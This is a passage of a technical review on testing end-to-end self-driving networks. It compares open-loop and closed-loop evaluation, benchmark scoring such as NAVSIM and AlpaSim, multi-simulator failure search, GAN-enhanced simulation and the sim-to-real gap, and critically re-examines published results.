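The DeepRoad, AdvGAN and PhysGAN results are mostly steering errors on recorded frames. How far such an error would move a car depends on how long it lasts and what the network does next.

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its axles are 2.7 metres apart, and its steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree that the front wheels turn. The network then makes a steering-wheel error of 10 degrees, which turns the front wheels by δ = 0.67 degrees. After t seconds at speed v, the car has moved sideways by about

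v² · t² · tan δ / (2 × 2.7)

| Duration of the error | Sideways movement | Change of heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.5 cm | 0.4° |
| 0.5 s | 12 cm | 1.9° |
| 1 s | 48 cm | 3.7° |
| 2 s | 1.9 m | 7.4° |

At 20 frames per second, an error on two frames moves the car half a centimetre sideways. It also leaves the car pointing slightly the wrong way, so it drifts another 10 centimetres every second until the network steers back. If the same error persists for 40 frames, the car ends up well out of its lane.

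An average error does not show this difference. If the error switched between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right every tenth of a second, the mean absolute error would still be 10 degrees, but the car would move only about 10 centimetres sideways in two seconds. If the front wheels themselves turned by 10 degrees at this speed, the turn would require a sideways acceleration of about 15 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the car would skid.

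### Three steering networks tested both ways

Codevilla, López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two networks with identical prediction errors can differ dramatically in how well they drive. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results scenario by scenario. They tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from the Udacity competition. Komanda takes sequences of images as input.

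They described each scenario by 32 properties of the road, the car, the weather and the surroundings, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of property values. Each scenario ran twice in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator:

- In the open-loop test, the simulator steered the car along the road and recorded the images and its own steering angles. The network then predicted an angle for each image. It failed if its mean absolute error was 2.5 degrees or more.
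- In the closed-loop test, the network steered. It failed if the car strayed more than about one metre from the lane centre at any point.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only open-loop | Failed only closed-loop | Failed both | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 | 60% |

The open-loop test missed between 53% and 79% of the closed-loop failures. The rank correlation between the average steering error and the largest distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three networks. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that small errors added up during the drive.

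Open-loop testing produced few false alarms. Of the 76 open-loop failures, 74 were also closed-loop failures, and the other two were borderline cases on short roads. However, the networks failed 83% of all the closed-loop tests, so most open-loop failures would have matched closed-loop failures by chance.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the 2.5-degree threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would move a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. They treated the steering error as the car's angle to its lane, as Zhou and colleagues did when setting the threshold for DeepBillboard. But turning the front wheels by 2.5 degrees for that long would move a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase about 4 metres, and an error of 0.6 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving their threshold did not change their conclusion,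 but the halved value is still twice as high as 0.6 degrees.

### Could open-loop tests replace some of the drives?

A simulated drive could take up to 30 minutes, so it would help to know in which scenarios testing on recorded images is enough. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for scenario properties that predict whether the two tests agree, using a program that learns if-then rules. For each rule, they simulated more scenarios until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. The work took more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation.

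The best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time, and it applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement beside them. The rules also differed between networks. Autumn's two tests disagreed in 95% of scenarios with curved roads, while Chauffeur's agreed in slightly more than half, because Chauffeur steered badly on curves in both tests.

The counts suggest that testers could at least skip the drive for scenarios with a large open-loop error and list them as failures. But a manufacturer would most like to trust the open-loop passes, and 150 of those 194 scenarios failed in closed-loop testing.

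### The last three seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute the finding that the two kinds of test disagree. They argue that an average over a whole drive can hide brief but serious errors. If a network is 1 degree off for 57 seconds and then 20 degrees off for 3 seconds, its average error is 1.95 degrees and it passes. They also point out that the simulator's driver and the network follow different paths, so the open-loop images may not include the views the network had before it left the lane.

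They retrained Autumn and Chauffeur for Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a matching simulator. To cause failures, they added 18 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, while the car drove. They measured the steering error only over the last three seconds before the car left the track. For each frame in those three seconds, they used as the correct angle the one recorded with the most similar image in the human-driven training data.

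With this method, large steering errors and failed drives coincided in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in the simulator, and in 83% and 86%, respectively, on the physical car. When errors were averaged over whole drives, as in the original study, the open-loop measure missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

The replication gives good evidence that failures rarely come from errors too small to measure. But its frames come from the failed drive, and a tester can find the last three seconds only after running that drive. It therefore does not show that a recording of someone else's driving would have predicted the failure. The earlier result still stands on that question, with the reservation about its threshold.

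On the physical car, Stocco and colleagues also found large errors where nothing went wrong. In one case, the human driver had corrected the car's course after taking a bend fast, while the network steered straight ahead. Both actions were reasonable, but the difference between them counted as an error.

### When staying close to the human path is worse

Planners that output a path have the same problem, because the usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by one of the groups behind the NAVSIM benchmark, gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h, and the other keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right and off the road.

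| Plan | Average distance from the human path | Simplified NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down in the lane | 18.75 m | 0.70 |
| Swerve off the road | 0.90 m | 0 |

The slower car falls behind by 8.3 metres every second, so it is soon far from the recorded positions, although it is safe. By this measure, the swerve looks about 20 times better. Scoring an attack by displacement would cause the same distortion, since making a planner brake gently would count as a greater success than pushing it off the road.

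Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average error is a poor measure of performance in the few difficult moments. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) still compared each network's outputs with recorded driving, but gave some errors more weight. They ran the network several times on the same input with some of its units randomly switched off, and weighted errors more heavily where the outputs varied most. In CARLA, this raised the correlation with closed-loop results by more than 13% over earlier measures. The correlation for those earlier measures was even weaker than previous studies had found.

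NAVSIM drops the distance altogether. It takes one recorded moment, simulates the planned path for four seconds without replanning, and lets the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays within the drivable area. TTC stands for time-to-collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A safe, comfortable plan that makes half the expected progress scores 0.79, and a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

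### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop scores?

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 planners. They found eight with both a NAVSIM score and a driving score on Bench2Drive, the set of closed-loop CARLA routes. The table gives the rank correlation between each NAVSIM measure and the driving score.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
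|---|---|
| Complete NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

For distance from the human path, the reported correlation across seven planners is −0.36, but the printed figures give −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero. NAVSIM's score is clearly the better guide, but with only eight planners, a standard approximation puts its true correlation anywhere between about 0.55 and 0.98. The ranges for progress and collisions overlap widely, so the ranking of the individual measures is uncertain. The collision measure also had little predictive value here because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

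SafeDrive is the main exception. It had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision, but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Excessive caution doesn't explain this low closed-loop score, although Wang and colleagues say it led to penalties for slow driving. They used the version of the Bench2Drive score that leaves those penalties out, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that beat it on Bench2Drive.

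The driving scores are themselves imprecise. They vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, and much of the Bench2Drive score for UniAD, one of the eight planners, came from the default controller. Errors on recorded images may be more closely linked to driving failures among similar networks. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a common pattern as networks in one family grew larger, but not across different designs.

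### Planners that cannot turn a corner

A correlation between total scores can hide a basic weakness. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues tested planners on 269 ordinary left and right turns from three closed-loop simulators that rebuild real streets: AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. The table shows the percentage of turns each planner completed. The last row shows the result when the simulator replays the recorded human drive.

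| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

In closed loop, the six planners completed 36% of the turns on average. The four planners with a score on NAVSIM's own turning samples succeeded on 86% to 95% of them, under a stricter rule. Other traffic seldom caused the closed-loop failures, since only about one failed turn in ten ended in an at-fault collision with a vehicle.

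NAVSIM does not detect the problem because every plan starts from a position the human driver reached. In about half of the turning samples, the car is already mid-turn, so the planner only has to continue. At the start of a turn, even a plan to drive straight often stays on the road for four seconds. In one example, such a plan scored 0.95, while a plan that took the turn scored 0.98.

To find out what goes wrong during a drive, Gao and colleagues turned or shifted the car slightly as it entered a junction. Turning it 4 degrees towards the planner's weaker side, which differed between planners, made three planners fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they otherwise completed. Shifting it 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. They also rotated the plans in 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while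 rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. A brief steering error can therefore cause a failure by changing the car's heading, even when the car has hardly moved sideways.

Training experiments by Gao and colleagues give further support. They started with an open-source lane-keeping network that completed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%. Adding corrected examples of situations the network had reached through its own driving, together with a rule-based speed controller, raised it to 76%. Removing the speed controller made no clear difference to the turns, but leaving out these examples lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

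Some of the gap between NAVSIM and closed-loop driving comes from the simulator and its controller rather than from accumulated errors. Planners did best on the simulator that their developers had used, completing 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller, their own network completed half as many turns.

### The AlpaSim challenge

In September 2026, KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab presented a public competition that moves the common test from NAVSIM to closed-loop driving in AlpaSim, which draws new camera images after every movement of the car. The score does not depend on how far the car is from the human driver's position at each moment.

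In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose entry came third, describe the scoring. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from the route corridor. Otherwise, the score is the distance covered divided by 80% of the human driver's distance, capped at 1. A car that covers 60% of the human driver's distance scores 0.75, so moderate slowing lowers the score little or not at all.

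The organisers run the submitted planners on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries, and each team has a fixed number of attempts. A planner must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second. KE:SAI introduced these limits because planners could score well on NAVSIM even if they were too large or too slow to run in a car.

DrivoR has a higher NAVSIM score than garage, but on 433 AlpaSim scenes it averaged 0.349 to garage's 0.774. The challenge organisers had trained garage in AlpaSim, which gave it an advantage. But garage also led by 55.2 points to 24.4 on Odyssey, which neither planner's developers had used. The other vehicles in AlpaSim still replay their recorded movements.

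### What an attack's success rate supports

AdvGAN shifts the steering output on 98% of recorded frames. This reveals a weakness in how the network maps images to steering, but it doesn't show how the attack would affect a drive.

Image errors may have little or no effect on driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative earlier attacks on object detectors caused a collision or a traffic violation in closed-loop tests. The paper attributes this to attack designs that ignored the rest of the driving system, and a redesign that accounted for it worked significantly better. The tested systems were modular, and their later stages may be able to compensate for a missed detection. A plain steering network has no such stages, but it can steer back when the next image shows the car off-centre.

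An attack can also be more dangerous than ordinary errors of the same size, because ordinary errors partly cancel out, while AdvGAN is trained to push the steering in the same direction on every image. The correlations measured on ordinary driving may therefore underestimate the harm from an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

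Attack studies could make their open-loop results more informative by reporting the direction of each error and how many consecutive frames it lasts. Combined with the car's speed and wheelbase, these give a rough estimate of how far the car would drift off course if nothing corrected the error. DeepRoad's counts of inconsistent frames include neither, so they do not allow this estimate. Researchers can establish whether the network would correct the error only by letting it steer.

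## Whether failures found in a simulator are real

A closed-loop test shows whether a car recovers from an error, but most such tests run in simulators, and a search will find failures caused by the simulator as readily as those caused by the network. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) compares one lane-keeping network's driving on the same 70-metre, three-bend road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and in Donkey Car's simulator. A search would therefore have reported this road as a failure in BeamNG but not in Udacity.

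### Different results from the same test

Even in a single simulator, an unchanged test can pass in one run and fail in the next. Sorokin and colleagues cite a study by Amini and colleagues that found such flaky tests to be quite common in driving simulation. One possible cause is poor synchronisation between the simulator and the driving system.

Before their experiments, Sorokin and colleagues drove 16 roads ten times each in every simulator. The car never left its lane, and its distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres. But they count a drive as a failure when the car strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre, so a variation of 0.3 metres could turn a pass into a failure on a road where the car typically strays 2 metres.

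Disagreement between simulators is a larger problem. Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures in each simulator separately, sampled the failing roads, and ran each one five times in each of the other two simulators. On average, the car failed in all ten runs on only 47% of these roads. This standard is strict, because a car that fails on a road 80% of the time in both simulators has only about an 11% chance of failing in all ten runs. Some of the other 53% may therefore expose real weaknesses that don't cause a failure in every run.

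Other disagreements look more like simulator artefacts. In BeamNG, but not in the other two simulators, the car often moved into the left lane after a sharp bend near the end of the road, perhaps because the road stops there. Udacity's car also steers less sharply than the others, which could explain why many failures occurred only in Udacity. The problem affects commercial simulators as well as free ones. Borg and colleagues, whose work the paper also cites, tested a pedestrian detection system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC and found inconsistent safety violations.

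### Searching in two simulators at once

Sorokin and colleagues' tool, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search. Each road has five segments, described by their angles and lengths, and a genetic algorithm changes these ten numbers. The search has four goals:

- a large distance from the lane centre in the first simulator
- a large distance from the lane centre in the second simulator
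- a small difference between these two distances
- a road unlike those already stored.

The algorithm compares roads on each of the four goals separately. It ranks a road lower if another road is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose three roads are equally unlike the stored ones. On road A, the car strays 2.5 metres in one simulator and 2.4 in the other. On road B, it strays 2.3 and 1.2 metres, so A is better on all three remaining goals and B ranks lower. On road C, it strays 2.9 and 1.0 metres. C still ranks alongside A because it has the largest distance in the first simulator. A straight road on which the car hardly strays can also rank highly, because its two distances are almost equal. The third goal, which favours similar distances, therefore encourages the simulators to agree on failures but doesn't guarantee it. MultiSim guarantees agreement at the end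 by reporting only the roads that failed in both simulators.

The researchers tested DAVE-2, a vision transformer (ViT) and a version of TCP, one of the CARLA agents, that they had retrained for lane-keeping. They checked MultiSim's failures by running each one five times in the third simulator, which the search had not used. On average, 70% failed every time, compared with 65% for digital siblings, an earlier method that searches each simulator separately and then combines the results.

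The gap between MultiSim's 70% and the 47% for single simulators overstates the benefit of searching in two. MultiSim's roads had failed in two simulators and had to fail in five more runs, while roads from the single-simulator searches had failed in one simulator and had to fail in ten more runs. The number of confirmed failures is a fairer measure. For DAVE-2, searching in the best pair of simulators found about as many as searching in Udacity alone, so a tester could have searched in one simulator and then checked the failures in the others. For TCP, searching in BeamNG and Udacity together found significantly more than searching in Udacity or Donkey Car alone.

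The best pair of simulators also depended on the network. When the pair was BeamNG and Donkey Car, the third simulator, Udacity, confirmed 99% of the failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. Udacity's car steers less sharply than the other two, so it will probably also fail on a road where they both fail. For TCP, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of failures confirmed.

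Each road takes two simulations instead of one. The table shows how much of the search time had passed, on average, when each method found its first confirmed failure. The full search took six hours for DAVE-2 and ViT and 3.5 hours for TCP.

| Simulators used in the search | DAVE-2 | ViT | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity | 23% | 45% | 59% |
| BeamNG | 26% | 51% | 80% |
| Donkey Car | 22% | 37% | 74% |
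| BeamNG and Donkey Car | 40% | 34% | 41% |
| BeamNG and Udacity | 56% | 60% | 31% |
| Udacity and Donkey Car | 35% | 57% | 31% |

Searching in two simulators delayed the first confirmed failure for DAVE-2, typically by about an hour, but led to an earlier one for TCP with every pair of simulators. Results varied widely between runs, and most of the differences are not statistically significant.

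To run fewer simulations, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey Car would disagree, and skipped roads where the predicted probability of disagreement was above 70%. They report 38% more confirmed failures on average. Nearly all of this gain comes from TCP, where confirmed failures rose from 4.1 to 8.3 per run, compared with 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and 15.5 to 15.8 for ViT.

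The skipped roads mostly lay between the passing and failing regions of the feature map. One would expect simulators to disagree there, since a small difference in physics is enough to change the result. But DeepJanus was built to explore this boundary, and a tester who wants to know where failure begins would lose many of the most informative roads by skipping them.

### SimFusion: when a cheap simulator is good enough

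MultiSim treats its simulators equally. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one and treats the detailed one as correct. It is meant to run the detailed simulator only when doing so is likely to change the result.

They first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two would agree on pass or fail. The search then works as follows:

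1. A genetic algorithm proposes a scenario, such as a pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross.
2. The classifier estimates the probability that the simulators agree.
3. If the probability is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one.
4. The result gives the scenario its fitness, and the algorithm uses the fittest scenarios to propose new ones.

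After the search, the researchers ran the failures from the simple simulator in the detailed one and counted only those that occurred again.

Neither of the systems tested with SimFusion is an end-to-end network. Autoware Mini is a modular driving system, tested with a crossing pedestrian and with a car cutting in. FrenetiX is a motion planner, tested in a highway lane change. The simple simulators supply the true positions of other road users and draw no camera images, so a network that steers from images could not run in them. Using SimFusion on such a network would require a fast simulator that still draws images, and would probably save less time.

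The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search. The surrogate method trains a model to predict a scenario's fitness and runs the detailed simulator only when the prediction is uncertain.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
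| Highway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator (3,085 instead of 4,500). The 3,085 runs exclude the 592 detailed runs that produced the training data. With those included, the reduction is 18% over six searches per scenario. With only one search per scenario, the training runs would outnumber the runs avoided. In the pedestrian scenario, where the training data took 7.4 hours to collect, SimFusion would have needed about 152 seconds per failure with one search instead of six, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone.

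The classifier's contribution is also doubtful. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. The random version must therefore have found roughly twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gains, which Sorokin and colleagues credit to the classifier, evidently came from running part of the search in a faster simulator.

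The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of this agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, or about 4% to 7% of those that failed in at least one. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a low-compute simulator can find failures.

The paper states that the simple simulator mostly erred by missing failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common. They also imply that the two systems' agreement rates are swapped. At least one set of figures must be mislabeled.

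To measure missed failures, Sorokin and colleagues later took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator during the search and ran them in the detailed one. The classifier had chosen the simple simulator for these scenarios because it predicted that both would give the same result, but 20% of the sampled pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway ones failed in the detailed simulator. A pass from SimFusion is therefore weak evidence of safety, though this need not matter to a tester who wants many failures quickly.

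### DESIGNATE: search with a GAN in the loop

SimFusion's detailed simulators still produce artificial images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) addresses this with DESIGNATE, a tool in which a search chooses the simulated scene and a GAN turns it into a realistic picture. The paper tests image segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. These networks did not steer a car, so the results are not evidence about end-to-end driving.

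The search varies the position and direction of the camera car in AirSim, an open-source simulator. AirSim supplies a map with the correct label for every pixel. Pix2PixHD, a GAN trained on labelled photographs of European streets from the Cityscapes dataset, turns this map into a street picture. DeepLabV3, the network being tested, then labels the picture, and DESIGNATE compares its labels with the original map.

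The search has two objectives. One is to lower the network's score for cars, called intersection over union:

correctly labelled car pixels / (correctly labelled + wrongly labelled as car + missed car pixels)

If a picture contains 1,000 car pixels and the network labels 1,000 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly, the score is 800 / (800 + 200 + 200), or 0.67. The other objective is to find varied pictures. DESIGNATE measures variety by passing each picture through a network trained on general photographs and calculating how far the picture's features are from those of the nearest stored picture.

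As in DeepRoad, the GAN may leave out a car that should be there. Attaoui and colleagues write that only a person can reliably detect this, so they use a rule of thumb. DESIGNATE discards the GAN's image if the network scores more than 0.1 higher on AirSim's original, on the assumption that the GAN has distorted the scene. This removes many bad images, but it also removes the failures that only a GAN could reveal, in which the network does well on the simulator's image and fails on an accurate, realistic one.

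The network scored zero on more than a quarter of DESIGNATE's pictures. For these to pass the filter, it must also have scored at most 0.1 on the simulator's images of the same scenes. The GAN may have guided the search to these scenes, but the network would have failed on them without the GAN.

The baselines included random camera positions with the same GAN, DESIGNATE without the GAN, DESIGNATE without the variety objective, and TACTIC, the tool that searches for critical weather with the MUNIT GAN. In pairwise comparisons, with ties counted as half, a DESIGNATE picture had the lower score 58% of the time against TACTIC, 61% against random positions and 67% against the version without the GAN. The version without the variety objective found even lower scores.

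DESIGNATE's pictures were also the most varied by its own feature distance, with a median of 15.0 between pairs, compared with 11.0 for random positions and 10.1 for TACTIC. But these distances are inconsistent with the threshold for a new kind of picture. Attaoui and colleagues set it at 18, which they describe as the median distance between random pictures, yet the largest distance between any two pictures in their random baseline was 12.3.

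The retraining results are more convincing because Attaoui and colleagues tested the retrained network on 500 real photographs. To retrain it, they added as many as 900 pictures from each method to the original 2,975 training photographs.

| Pictures added to the training data | Median score for cars | Average score for cars |
|---|---|---|
| None, original network | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| None, trained for longer | 0.84 | 0.74 |
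| TACTIC | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Random positions with GAN | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Search without GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The GAN alone and the search alone each helped only slightly more than longer training, while combining them raised the median by 0.08. The images DESIGNATE found must therefore have had something in common with difficult real streets, even if individual images are open to doubt.

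Applying the method to a steering network seems feasible, since a simulator can compare the steering with the lane's known position. For a closed-loop test, the GAN would also have to keep consecutive frames consistent. In this method, Pix2PixHD translates each image separately, which could cause the kind of flicker that may have disrupted Autumn on DeepRoad's rainy images.

### Comparisons with physical vehicles

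A result that several simulators reproduce may still not hold on a real road, because simulators can share the same errors. MultiSim's three simulators all showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunshine. Two of them, Udacity and Donkey Car, are built on the same game engine and model the car as a rigid body. A driving network could pass a test in all three and still fail on a real road with low sun or a worn lane line.

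The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2018 and May 2026, that measured this gap or tried to reduce it. Only eight of them tested end-to-end driving systems, compared with 29 that tested modular ones. (Two studies tested both.) The review leaves out preprints, which are common in this field, but eight studies are still too few for general conclusions about end-to-end networks.

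Physical vehicles are more common in the research as a whole. Full-size vehicles appear in 76 of the studies and small ones in nine, while 91 report no hardware. The set-ups often mix real and simulated elements. Sim-on-Wheels, for example, tests how a real moving car responds to virtual road users. Other studies compare an object detector's results on recorded and simulated images. These comparisons can show whether the simulated images are realistic enough for the detector, but not how errors build up once a network steers.

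Much of the physical evidence for end-to-end networks comes from small cars such as Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude from comparisons with such cars that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical vehicle, and they warn that results from a small vehicle do not establish how a full-size one would behave. The evidence for digital siblings, a method that combines two simulators, is weaker still. The two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but the predictions were checked against a digital twin, a simulated copy of a small car, rather than the car itself.

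A simulator can show failures that would not happen on the road, which wastes engineers' time, or miss failures that would, which creates false confidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that studies run the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world and report how often each error occurs. After a search, a tester needs to drive some of the passing scenarios on a test track as well as the failing ones, because the failing ones can reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

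Even with more realistic images, a failure found in a simulator may not occur on a real road. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that an image can improve without changing how the car drives, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car only just brakes in time. They also cite evidence that real and artificial images that look alike can produce different internal responses in a network. In a modular system, engineers can compare the objects detected in simulation with those detected on the road to see where the difference begins. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of detected objects, so engineers often have to change one property of the simulation at a time and observe how the car drives.

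### Use in industry

Companies routinely test driving systems in simulation, and Sorokin and colleagues call it their default method, but that does not mean they search for failures or use GANs. The testers and researchers whom Liao and colleagues surveyed also wanted better testing criteria, so generating more tests would solve only part of their problem. The reality-gap review cannot show what companies do internally, because it covers published research and, by its own account, may underrepresent that work.

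One technical obstacle is that driving software usually works with one particular simulator. To check a failure in another, a company has to connect the software to it and rebuild the roads, traffic and sensors there. Even for simple lane-keeping, Sorokin and colleagues needed two computers, because BeamNG does not run on Linux and Udacity would not run on their Windows machine. For complete driving systems, they call this an open engineering problem.

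Attaoui and colleagues report from their work with automotive and space companies that many settings, such as car interiors and the surfaces of other planets, lack a realistic simulator. Published tools could save companies some of the work, but 80% of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed released no code, data or other material.

Companies are also limited in what they can do with the results. United Nations guidelines for automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP accepts some virtual tests if the manufacturer has checked its simulation against physical ones, but the procedure allows idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives perfect information about its surroundings. A modular system's planner can take a list of true positions, but this does not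 suit a network that steers directly from camera images. It would also leave perception untested, where many of the failures found by search and GANs arise.

Safety approval may also require an estimate of how often a system will fail, which a search does not provide. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even after a simulation has been approved, retraining the network or changing a sensor model can require new physical comparisons. Engineers may retrain an end-to-end network often, so they could have to repeat these comparisons regularly.
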